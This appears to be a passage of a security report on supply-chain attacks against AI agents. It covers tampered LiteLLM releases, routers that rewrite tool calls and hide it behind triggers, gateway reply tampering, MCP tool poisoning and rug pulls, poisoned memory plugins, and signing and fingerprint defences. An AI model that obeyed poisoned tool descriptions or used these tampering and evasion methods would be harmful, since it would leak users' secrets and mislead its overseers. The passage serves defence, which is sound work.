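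The malicious code searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud credentials and keys for model providers, and sent them to the attackers. It also installed a backdoor that checked the attackers' server for new programs every 50 minutes. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when LiteLLM's proxy module loaded. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, ran it whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM. A mistake in the code launched so many processes that computers crashed, which led a researcher to discover the malicious code. The researcher had LiteLLM installed only because a plugin for the code editor Cursor depended on it.

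Trend Micro estimates that PyPI quarantined the versions about three hours after publication, while *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, reports that they were available for about 40 minutes.

The malware that Trend Micro describes in the LiteLLM incident stole credentials but did not alter prompts or replies. When Trend Micro published its analysis, there was no public confirmation that the attackers had used the stolen credentials. The backdoor accepted any program the attackers sent, so they could have installed one that altered prompts or replies. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues treat the incident as a large-scale case of reply tampering. Control of the gateway made such tampering possible, but the evidence shows only theft.

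LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release process. Their *Security Update* (2026) announced version 1.83.0, the first from a new system with isolated build environments, and published SHA-256 checksums for earlier versions that the developers had audited. But on 21 October, attackers compromised the release process again and published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for running remote commands. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers had to defeat several independent controls. Pinning would have protected customers from both attacks, as long as they did not approve a malicious version on the day it appeared.

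A gateway can also leak keys without any malicious code. Crosley describes CVE-2026-84377, a flaw that let any authenticated user of a LiteLLM gateway make it send a request, along with the gateway's provider keys, to an address the user chose. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check ignored settings nested inside other fields. As in the LangSmith attack, an outsider supplies the address to which the software sends a key. But here the address arrives in a single request and the stored configuration does not change, so a fingerprint of that configuration would not reveal the attack.

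### A test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues measured how often routers misbehave. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's account of the full text, they opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside an isolated test environment. They gave the agent tasks that normally lead it to run commands, install packages and edit files. They then executed every tool call the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call to include an attacker-controlled command or package.

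Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. The researchers had also placed Amazon cloud keys in the traffic, and someone later used keys that had passed through 17 of the free routers. This does not prove that the operators of those routers stole the keys, because a company further along the chain could have taken them. In another test, which included the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, someone emptied the wallet, which held less than $50.

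Two of the nine hid their behaviour. One altered tool calls only after the first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it. The other acted only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Some of the 419 routers with no observed tampering may have had triggers that the tests did not activate.

The 2.1% rate (nine of 428 routers) is not an estimate for gateways in general. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free ones mainly used two open-source templates. The sample did not include gateways that companies run for their own staff, or well-known services such as OpenRouter.

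The researchers also showed how an honest router could expose its users. They set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The decoys processed about two billion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) and received 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker who controlled the decoys could have rewritten a command and had it run immediately.

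The researchers tested four agent programs, and none checked whether a reply was authentic. When the team sent altered tool calls through its own proxy, the programs accepted all the calls with a changed command and 99.6% of those with a changed package name. Acceptance here means only that a call arrived in a valid form, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped it from running.

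The researchers then tried three defences that users could adopt without help from a provider. The most effective was a rule that allowed downloads only from approved websites and installations only of approved packages. It blocked every attack in the first test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. But it failed every time against an attacker who knew about the rule and hosted the malicious file on an approved site. A scanner that looked for unusual tool calls flagged 89.0% of simple attacks, but only 50.0% of those that swapped a package name, and also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The third defence was a log, which helps investigate an attack but does not stop one.

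### Rewriting one field of a reply

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a malicious gateway could do undetected. They divide a reply into prose, which a person reads, and fields that determine what the agent does, such as the name and arguments of a tool call. Their gateway takes the model's original reply and changes one of these fields. It can then have the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match.

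The researchers ran the attack with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the agent had to fix real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, while the gateway inserted a security weakness into each fix. The bugs came with public tests, which check whether the software works but not whether it is secure. A security test hidden from the agent failed in 69.0% of attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of unattacked runs. The public tests passed in 51.7% of attacked runs and 58.1% of unattacked runs.

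The public tests passed in only 51.7% of runs, so the paper's introduction is wrong to imply that they passed in all of the 69.0% that had a security weakness. At least one run in six had both a security weakness and a failed public test, and the failure might have alerted a developer. A second experiment, with 100 shorter programming problems for each model, gives clearer evidence, because 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour.

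In a demonstration with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gateway changed a single line so that a website would no longer neutralise harmful code in users' text. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. This happened with all five models.

The attack also worked outside programming. On the Agent Security Bench, a collection of tasks for agents in ten roles, it redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases, while direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6%. The paper notes that this comparison isn't fair, because a prompt injection has to get the model to follow it, whereas the gateway changes the reply after the model has finished.

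Most detectors did poorly on the altered code. The best one looked for statistically unusual text and, with false alarms limited to 5%, caught 30% of the attacks on the programming problems and 9% of those on Django. Luo and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that nobody can distinguish the altered replies afterwards. Even when the gateway had used the expected model to polish the text, a statistical test of whether replies came from that model flagged 54.2% of runs, compared with the roughly 5% expected for genuine replies. Polishing also roughly doubles the tokens used on each altered turn, which could show up on the user's bill.

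The number of people exposed is uncertain. The researchers examined 25 popular applications for which a custom model address would make sense, and found that 23 accepted users' own keys or a custom address. This shows that using a gateway is usually possible, but it doesn't measure how often people use one.

### Replies signed by the model provider

Both research teams propose that model providers sign their replies. This resembles DKIM, in which the sender's mail domain signs an email so that the recipient can detect changes made in transit. Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c, with a signing program on the provider's side and a small local program, called a shim, beside the user's agent.

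A signature over the exact bytes of a reply would often fail for harmless reasons, because honest gateways may reorder fields or change spacing. The signing program therefore first reduces the reply to a standard form containing only the tool calls, in order, and the reason why the model stopped. This step is called canonicalisation. The program then signs the following record:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

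Here s identifies the session, t identifies the turn, q is the request, and c is the part of the reply that determines the agent's actions. κ is canonicalisation and H is a hash function. The shim calculates the same record from the request it sent and the reply it received, and lets the agent act only if the record matches and the signature is valid. If the gateway changes the recipient of the shop's email, H(κ(c)) changes and the shim rejects the call. The gateway also cannot reuse an old signed reply, because the session or turn would be wrong.

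The gateway might remove the signature. To catch this, the shim stores the provider's public key in advance, along with a rule that replies from this provider must be signed, and treats a missing signature as an attack. The gateway can still block the reply, but the user would notice.

In the tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered programming replies and none of 694 unaltered replies from another set of tasks. It added about 3 milliseconds to a typical model call of almost 18 seconds. However, the only harmless changes tested were reordered fields and different spacing. The tests did not cover gateways that reassemble a streamed reply or translate between providers' formats, and either process could cause false rejections.

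The signature does not cover ordinary prose. It would protect the text of the shop's refund email, because that text is an argument of the `send_email` call. But if the shop displayed the model's answer directly in a chat window, the gateway could still change the refund period from 30 days to 14.

Signing also does not stop a gateway from reading and copying secrets. An optional layer in sign-c encrypts the messages between the shim and the provider's signing program, leaving only details such as the model's name readable for routing. This encryption could have protected conversations passing through a malicious router, but not the keys that the LiteLLM malware collected from the computers where it ran.

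As with packages, a valid signature does not make the content safe. If an attacker has altered the system prompt before it reaches the shim, the model may request a harmful action and the provider will sign it. The attack on LangSmith prompts could also bypass the shim, because an agent uses the shim only if its model address points there, and a malicious manifest could replace that address with the attacker's.

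Users must also get the shim's key and rules through a channel that the gateway's operator does not control. A signed reply, like a package's provenance attestation, is useful only to someone who already knows whose signature to expect. Users of hermes-px got their client program from the attacker, who could have supplied a false key or left out the check.

The main obstacle is that providers would have to take part. Luo and colleagues put their own signing program in front of the models, and Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes running the router inside protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. Until providers or router operators adopt one of these defences, the shop can avoid tampering by third-party routers only by connecting to the provider directly. If it needs a gateway, it can run its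 own, but then has to protect it from the kind of compromise that affected LiteLLM.

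## Incident reports on vector-database clients and memory plugins

Even with a direct connection to the model provider, the shop relies on outside code to fetch part of what the model reads. Its workflow searches the vector database through a client library, a package that sends queries to the database and returns the results. Some agents also have a memory plugin, which runs the same kind of search on notes from earlier conversations. In September 2026, attackers compromised one of these plugins to steal credentials.

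### How retrieval works

Before the shop can search its help articles, software splits them into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector database stores each vector next to its text. Common ones include Chroma, Qdrant, Milvus, Weaviate and Pinecone.

When a customer writes in, the same embedding model turns the message into a vector, q. The client sends q to the database, which looks for the stored vectors d that are most similar to it. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

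cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If q is (0.6, 0.8), a passage about late refunds with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and one about gift wrapping with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6. The database returns the highest-scoring passages, and the workflow pastes their text into the prompt.

| Step | What a sound client does | What a tampered client could do |
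|---|---|---|
| Storing a passage | Sends the text and its vector to the database | Write false records, or pair a false text with the vector of a common question |
| Sending a question | Sends the question's vector to the shop's database | Copy the question, or send it to a different server |
| Receiving the results | Hands over the passages in order of similarity | Drop, reorder or replace passages |

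A compromised vector-database client can do as much harm by reordering results as by dropping them, because many workflows use only the first few. The workflow or a framework usually builds the prompt, so the client normally affects the prompt only through the passages it returns.

A malicious client or plugin that runs in the same process as the rest of the application could change the requests the application sends to a model. OSV's *MAL-2026-4445* (2026) describes a memory plugin that replaced the application's function for web requests and added a block of system text to requests for Anthropic's models. OSV withdrew the record six days after publishing it, so the record is not evidence that the plugin was malicious. But other packages could use the same technique, and a check on the stored system prompt would miss the added text because the code inserts it only when the application sends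 the request.

### One replaced refund passage

Suppose the shop updates its database client to a version an attacker has tampered with. A customer asks why a refund has not arrived, and the database returns the usual two help articles and one old support ticket. One article says that refunds take five working days and that customers don't need to do anything. The client replaces this passage with one telling customers with late refunds to confirm their card details on a "refund page" that belongs to the attacker.

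The model reads what looks like the shop's policy, writes an email containing the link and requests a call to `send_email` with the customer's correct address. The customer receives a phishing message from the shop's real mailbox. A model that resists prompt injection well might still send it, because the passage contains a false claim about refunds but no instruction to the model.

The system prompt, tool definitions and workflow graph are unchanged, and an employee who looked up the article in the database's console would find the correct text. The evidence is in the client's package, whose files differ from the previous version's. A fingerprint that covered installed packages would reveal the update, and pinning the old version would have prevented it.

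The shop could also check the passages themselves. It could record a hash of each passage in its approved help articles, then have a separate program check retrieved passages against those hashes before they enter the prompt. This would catch the false refund passage but not a missing passage, because the remaining ones would all be genuine. It also would not work for customers' tickets, which have no approved version and change too often for a configuration fingerprint to include them.

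### Poisoned documents and server flaws

A vector-database client can work correctly and still deliver text that an attacker planted in a document, such as a support ticket. Attackers can poison an agent's memory in the same way. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that an assistant can pick up a false fact from an ordinary email and act on it weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. The attack requires no malware or stolen password. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, told IT Pro that security researchers were still the main users of the technique and that attackers had not yet adopted it widely.

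A poisoned document must also be retrieved by the search, so its vector has to be close to that of the customer's question. It stays in the database, where staff can find and delete it. A tampered client can replace any result for any question without leaving a trace in the database, but getting hostile code into the client is usually harder than filing a ticket.

An attacker can combine the two methods. Memory plugins write records as well as read them, so a tampered plugin could plant false memories that would remain after the company reinstalled a clean version. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of the agent-memory company Vectorize, names plugins, skills and MCP integrations as likely routes for planting memories. This is a vendor's opinion about what attackers could do, not a report of an attack.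 Latimer also says that investigators most need to know where a false memory came from, but if the plugin records each memory's origin, a tampered version could falsify that record too.

Warning the model about where a memory came from helps only partly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* describes controlled tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev. In these tests, a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. A tampered client could also remove the warning.

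A flaw in the database server could let an intruder write records without logging in. The intruder could then edit the refund article itself, and every client would return the false text. The shop would have to repair the server and restore the article from a backup. Replacing the client would not help, and the client's hash would match throughout. An intruder who had stolen the database's key could do the same damage without exploiting a flaw.

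### The MemTensor compromise

MemTensor's MemOS is an open-source memory system for language models and agents, and has about 11,500 stars on GitHub. On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of its Python package, MemoryOS, and of an npm plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. The plugin normally recalls relevant memories before the agent processes a prompt and adds new ones after a run, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

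| Package | Malicious versions | Last safe version before the attack | When the malicious code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin` (npm) | 0.1.21, 0.1.23, 0.1.25 | 0.1.20 | When OpenClaw's gateway started, and at every memory recall |
| `MemoryOS` (PyPI) | 2.0.34 | 2.0.33 | When an application loaded the package's `memos` module |

Versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 of the npm plugin were clean. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of foreign press reports, suggests that the attackers were testing improvements to their code between normal releases. A customer who carefully reviewed version 0.1.22 would have found nothing wrong but could still have received malware with the next update.

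All four malicious versions contained a program called sckit, which the attackers had built into the packages' ordinary functions. As 林 notes, they did not start it from an installation script, so blocking such scripts would not have stopped it. Each time the npm plugin recalled a memory, it passed sckit the user's prompt and the environment variables of the process running the plugin. If the shop's agent had used this plugin, sckit would have received each customer's message whenever the agent looked for relevant memories.

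The program searched for cloud keys, package-registry tokens, SSH keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers' server. SC Media reports that the plugin also exposed prompts to the attackers, and advises users to treat any secret typed into a prompt during that time as stolen.

None of these reports describes altered memories or search results. The attackers could have gone further, because sckit could receive new tasks from their server, according to an analysis by the security company SafeDep quoted in The Hacker News. Sckit also contained templates for inserting itself into other packages and GitHub workflows. No spread to other projects was known by 26 September, according to 林.

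The npm releases lacked `gitHead`, a metadata field that identifies the version of the source code a package was published from. The security company Socket concluded from this that the releases had not come from MemTensor's normal automated build, SC Media reports. The account that published them had published legitimate versions before, so Socket suspected that someone had taken it over.

SafeDep instead found that the attackers had pushed changes to MemTensor's GitHub projects that made the automated release process leak its publishing tokens. 林 adds that these changes came through the same maintainer's GitHub account. Both explanations could be true, because someone who controlled that account could have extracted a token from the release process and then published the packages from another computer, which would explain the missing metadata.

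A customer could have treated the missing `gitHead` field as a warning without analysing the code, by rejecting any release that lacked metadata its predecessors had. But the publisher's own software fills in that field, so a more careful attacker could easily have defeated this check by supplying a plausible value. A signed provenance attestation would be harder to forge from another computer, although attackers who could alter the release process might have been able to obtain a genuine one.

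The malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, according to 林. Zanki (2026) published Socket's report, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, at 09:16 UTC, so customers who waited a day before installing new releases would have had time to see it. Those who relied on the registries to remove the packages were less well protected. When The Hacker News reported the attack that day, PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS, but npm still offered the malicious plugin.

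SC Media advises affected users to remove the malware, replace exposed secrets and check their own packages for unexpected releases, but it does not mention checking stored memories or documents. The shop would have good reason to check these, because sckit looked for database connection strings, among other secrets, and these strings can contain everything a program needs to log in. A thief with a working connection string could edit the refund article using an untampered client. Changing the password would lock the thief out but would not restore the article.

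### vectordb-engine and the OpenSearch client

The evidence against the Python package vectordb-engine, whose name suggested a vector database, concerns what happened during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-4814* (2026), published on 26 May, lists one version, 1.0.0, and combines findings from Amazon Inspector (a security-scanning service) and an analyst known as kam193.

When someone installed the package, its code hashed the computer's name together with a hidden value and stopped unless the result matched one of three stored hashes. Anyone who read the code could test a guess at a target computer's name, but could not read the three names from their hashes. A researcher who installed the package on an ordinary test machine would have seen no theft. The package file was the same for everyone, so its hash could not have shown customers whether they were targets.

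The two analyses differ on what would have happened on a matching computer. Amazon Inspector describes code that collected the computer's name, the username, operating system details and the values of certain environment variables, and sent them to a storage account on Microsoft's cloud. kam193 describes code that downloaded another, probably malicious, program, and considered the code incomplete. Both classify the package as malicious. The record contains no victims' names and no reports of interference with searches, so it is evidence of a targeted attack under a database-like name, not of a client that tampered with retrieval.

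A campaign on 11 May 2026 released malicious versions of the JavaScript client for OpenSearch, a search engine that can also search vectors. The client had about 1.3 million weekly downloads, though that figure does not measure how many applications installed a malicious version. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions in the whole campaign, across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The campaign also hit software kits from the model developer Mistral AI, so an application could have received hostile code through both its database client and its model client.

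As of early December 2026, no known public report describes a real attack in which a client dropped, reordered or replaced retrieved passages. Attackers may prefer to steal credentials because they can use or sell them immediately. Such attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because a rewritten passage is hard to recognise afterwards unless the victim kept a copy of the exact text that the client returned.

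## Registry counts: how often tools and skills change after release

The attackers in the MemTensor case had to publish a new version and wait for customers to install it. The operator of a remote MCP server can skip both steps, because the server sends its tool definitions each time a client requests them. In a rug pull, whoever controls a tool keeps it harmless until users approve it, then makes it malicious.

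### How a rug pull works

Suppose the shop gets `send_email` from a server that another company runs. On Monday, the shop's client sends a `tools/list` request and receives this description of the tool: "Sends an email from the shop's mailbox." An employee reads it and approves the tool. On Friday, the client requests the list again. The name is still `send_email`, but the description now also includes an instruction for the model to copy every email to an "archive" address.

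If the client stored only the approved tool's name, it finds a match and passes the new description to the model without asking anyone. If it stored a hash of the whole definition, the new definition's hash doesn't match and the client can stop.

The security company Invariant Labs first warned about these attacks on MCP servers in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, which introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description. Ten days later, the company's *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a scanner for tool poisoning and "MCP Rug Pulls". The developer Simon Willison (2025) helped spread the warning, repeating an example by Elena Cross in which a tool looks safe when the user approves it on the first day but is diverting the user's API keys by the seventh.

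Invariant Labs also built a demonstration, described by the security vendor PolicyLayer, in which a server offered a harmless tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. The second time the server started, it returned a new description with instructions for the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server. The researchers used the code editor Cursor, but the attack works on any client that remembers approvals and does not check for changed definitions. A check on the WhatsApp server would have found nothing wrong, because only the other server's definition had changed.

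### postmark-mcp

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was postmark-mcp, an npm package that impersonated the email service Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered it in September 2025, the developer copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own address. Postmark had not published its server on npm, so users searching there would not have found the genuine package.

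The postmark-mcp package turned malicious about two days after its first release, whereas Koi's report suggests that such a tool can earn trust for months first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release to 15 September and the last, version 1.0.18, to 17 September. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is uncertain because Koi assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been of the clean versions.

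The tool's definition probably never changed. Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, and its schema has fields for a recipient, a subject and a body, but none for blind copies. The hidden address is in the function that runs when the model calls the tool, and Snyk found no other notable difference from version 1.0.15. After each email, the tool's response to the model named only the intended recipient. A hash of the definition would therefore have stayed the same after the update, while a hash of the package would have changed.

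Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the hidden line out. Many customers instead configure their agents to use the latest version of a server. These agents fetch any new release each time they load, according to Help Net Security's summary of Noma Security research, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). The developer deleted postmark-mcp from npm after Koi asked about it, but installed copies kept sending out users' emails.

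### The skills.sh campaign

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In the same research, Noma Security argued in May 2026 that skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that users have to update by hand. In July, an attacker used skills.sh, a public marketplace for skills, to get around that obstacle.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from the attacker's public commits. On 2 July, the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh with their original harmless text, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program collected SSH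 keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. That day the skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list, and six of them together showed about 46,600 installs.

The skills stayed malicious for three weeks before the marketplace and GitHub removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs. By then, their displayed installs totalled more than 1.7 million. This total combines several skills and can count the same user many times, so the number of victims is unknown. Analysts were quicker to catch two malicious packages that the same attacker put on PyPI in July, finding one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

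Noma Security's argument still holds for someone who installed a skill before 11 July, because that copy would have stayed clean until the user updated it. Comparing the update with a fingerprint from the first installation would then have revealed the change. But people who installed the skills later got the malicious version first, and the install count that may have persuaded them included installs of the harmless version.

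The attacker put the download command in a secondary document, which an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. A fingerprint would therefore have to cover every file in a skill. Even then, it would not cover the program that the command downloaded, which the attacker could replace without changing the skill.

### A census of the official registry

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counts changes across the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. In August 2026, the registry contained 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. A record can include a short description of the server, its installable packages and the addresses of its remote endpoints.

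Kraishan compared these three fields between consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. At least one field had changed in 51.1% of them. A server can appear in several rows of this table, which leaves out the rarer kinds of change:

| What changed | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
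| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and found at least one silent change in 40.6% of the 8,900 servers. Any rewritten description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake, so a silent change need not involve concealment. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description.

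The percentages also exclude the 12,743 servers with only one version, because they had no other version to compare it with. Of all servers in the registry, 21.0% changed and 1.7% moved their endpoint to another host.

Those moves are the closest equivalent of a rug pull that the registry records. A client that looks up the server by name would start sending its requests to a different machine, and the protocol would not notify the user. A client that had saved the old address would keep using it. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious and expects most to be routine, such as a change of hosting company. But the registry record looks the same whether the owner moved the server or an attacker took it over.

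Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was 0 days. Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This does not follow, because people install servers at different times, and someone who installs a server three months after its release may well review a version that has stopped changing.

### Odds, precision and malice

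Kraishan also downloaded the source code of 14,353 servers and scanned it for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness, such as servers that accept connections without a login. Of these servers, 6,699 had several versions. Those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

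odds = p / (1 − p)

If 10% of the servers without a silent change had such a finding, their odds would be 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of about 0.33 for servers with a silent change, or a probability of about 25%. These servers would then be about two and a half times as likely to have such a finding, although their odds would be about three times as high.

The odds ratio shows an association, not that changing a description makes a server less secure. Kraishan's explanation is that poorly managed projects tend to have both problems. Project size may also contribute, because a scanner has more chances to find a pattern in a large project, and a large project probably changes its registry entry more often. Kraishan found that size was strongly related to scanner findings but did not adjust this odds ratio for it.

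Many of the findings were also false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 165 to be correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for unpinned dependencies to 0.17 for command injection, where outside input can reach a system command. The pooled figure gives rare and common weaknesses equal weight, and weighting each class by the number of servers it affected would raise it to about 0.68. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a high-severity weakness, compared with 11.1% before the correction.

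A correct finding is not evidence of malice either. An honest developer who forgets to require a login produces a finding, and one who switches hosting companies produces drift. The scanner can also miss malicious behaviour, because none of its eight classes covers a hidden blind copy like the one in postmark-mcp.

### The missing tool definitions

None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. If the shop's email supplier rewrote the description of `send_email` on Friday, the registry would show no change. Researchers therefore can't use the registry to count the changes that matter most to an agent, and Kraishan's figures probably understate how unstable the servers are. Some earlier definitions can be recovered from old releases of a package, but a tool's responses can also change while its version and definition stay the same.

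Kraishan partly worked around this gap by extracting 69,027 tool declarations from source code. The scanner found no tool poisoning, and Kraishan concludes that openly worded poisoning affects at most 0.027% of the 14,353 scanned servers. That limit is too low because the declarations came from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.09% for those repositories alone. The scanner would also miss disguised instructions, and a remote server's operator can send definitions that differ from the public code.

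Kraishan recommends that the registry store every version of a server's tool definitions and require users to consent again when an endpoint moves to another host. Without that version history, researchers must connect to the servers repeatedly to count changed definitions.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to connect to 400 servers drawn at random from those published on npm for local use. Only 195 completed the connection. Another 53 needed credentials, 150 failed to start and two had unavailable packages. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, but Afsar connected to each server only once and so could not measure how often the tools' definitions change.

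Afsar also found that the share of servers available only at a remote address grew from 42.6% on 14 July 2026 to 49.7% on 22 August. Users of these servers have no package to pin or hash. They can compare the definitions the server sends, but they cannot check the code that runs when the model calls a tool.

### Changes over 89 days

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which Afsar cites, measured the registry with the kind of hash that a configuration fingerprint uses. The study used 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, and calculated two SHA-256 hashes for each server, one of its whole registry entry and one of its description. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots, 75.2% never changed. The most active 5% produced 61.2% of all the changes.

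In Bharti's study, 24.8% of servers changed, compared with just over half in Kraishan's. The figures differ mainly because Kraishan's covers only servers with several versions. As a share of the whole registry, Kraishan's figure is 21.0%, which is close to Bharti's. The two are still not strictly comparable, because Kraishan looked at three fields over almost a year, while Bharti counted a change to any part of the entry over three months.

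Bharti also followed groups of servers from a fixed starting date. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries changed, but only 3.3% of the descriptions. A simpler calculation gives a much higher figure. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed, and if each day's changes affected a random selection of servers, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

An estimate based on the daily rate is about three times too high, because the same few servers change repeatedly. A company that used the daily rate to decide how long an approval stays valid would review most of its servers far too often.

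Bharti tested whether rechecking could be reduced by ranking servers on their past changes and rechecking only the top 5%. Ranking them by description changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. A description that had changed before was 4.8 times as likely to change again, but only 5.0% of servers had any such history, so the ranking had no way to order the rest. It also missed new servers, which accounted for about half of all description changes.

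Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry as a backup. At the end of the study, about 39 descriptions changed each day, so rechecking only those would cover a small fraction of the roughly 19,000 servers. A full weekly sweep would require checking about 2,700 servers a day.

The first hash must also come from current data. Bharti's scanner evaluates servers by their descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts referred to text the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the text was already out of date at the time of the verdict because the scanner was using an old copy of the registry.

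The 75.2% of servers that never changed in Bharti's count may still be unstable or unsafe. If Afsar's sample is representative, many registry entries belong to servers that no longer start, which nobody is likely to update. The registry also limits a description to 100 characters and keeps it separate from the tool definitions that the model reads, so the email supplier could change `send_email` every week and its server would still count as unchanged.

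### Tools that were never clean

Change detection requires a clean version to compare with, and many malicious tools may never have had one. For its *Plug and Pray* report (2026), the security company OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version".

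The article does not state what the 82% is a percentage of, but it most likely means that 82% of the MCP servers OX Security had flagged were already malicious when it first saw them. If so, the figure does not measure how common malicious servers are. The sentences around it concern MCP servers, and the article gives other results as shares of flagged servers, such as the 22% that contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. The 82% cannot plausibly be a share of all 542,207 components, or even of all the MCP servers among them, because that would make most of the software in the study malicious.

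"First observed" may also not mean "first published". The analysis ran from July to October 2026, so a server that turned malicious in June could appear in it as malicious from the start. Some of the 82% may therefore have had clean versions that OX Security never saw.

If the shop installed one of these servers, it would have no clean baseline, as with hermes-px, and might get its first warning when the attacker improved or removed the malicious code. Pinning would keep the malicious version in place. The figure most likely means that OX Security had seen a clean first version of only 18% of the flagged servers. If so, comparing versions could have exposed at most 18% of them.

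Customers may still be able to detect an impostor by comparing it with the original project. Someone who compared postmark-mcp with Postmark's own code on GitHub could have found the added line without an earlier version of the package, and the altered Paperclip skills also differed from the originals. The comparison works only if the customer knows which project the attacker copied and can read the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers cannot verify the code.

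## How a configuration fingerprint is built and checked

To notice that the description of `send_email` has changed, the shop needs a record of the approved version. A configuration fingerprint is such a record for the whole workflow. It can be a single hash, but a separate hash for each part of the configuration, plus a root hash computed over all of them, is more useful.

### The procedure

For the shop's refund workflow, the procedure has eight steps:

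1. Choose the fields that determine what the agent may do, such as the system prompt and the model's address.
2. Canonicalise each field, so that harmless differences in formatting do not change its hash.
3. Hash each part separately.
4. Combine the part hashes into one root hash.
5. Have a person review the configuration, then store the approved hashes, with a full copy of what they cover, where the agent cannot write.
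6. Recompute the hashes at set times, for example at start-up, before each run and whenever the client fetches tool definitions.
7. Compare the new root hash with the approved one and, if they differ, compare the part hashes.
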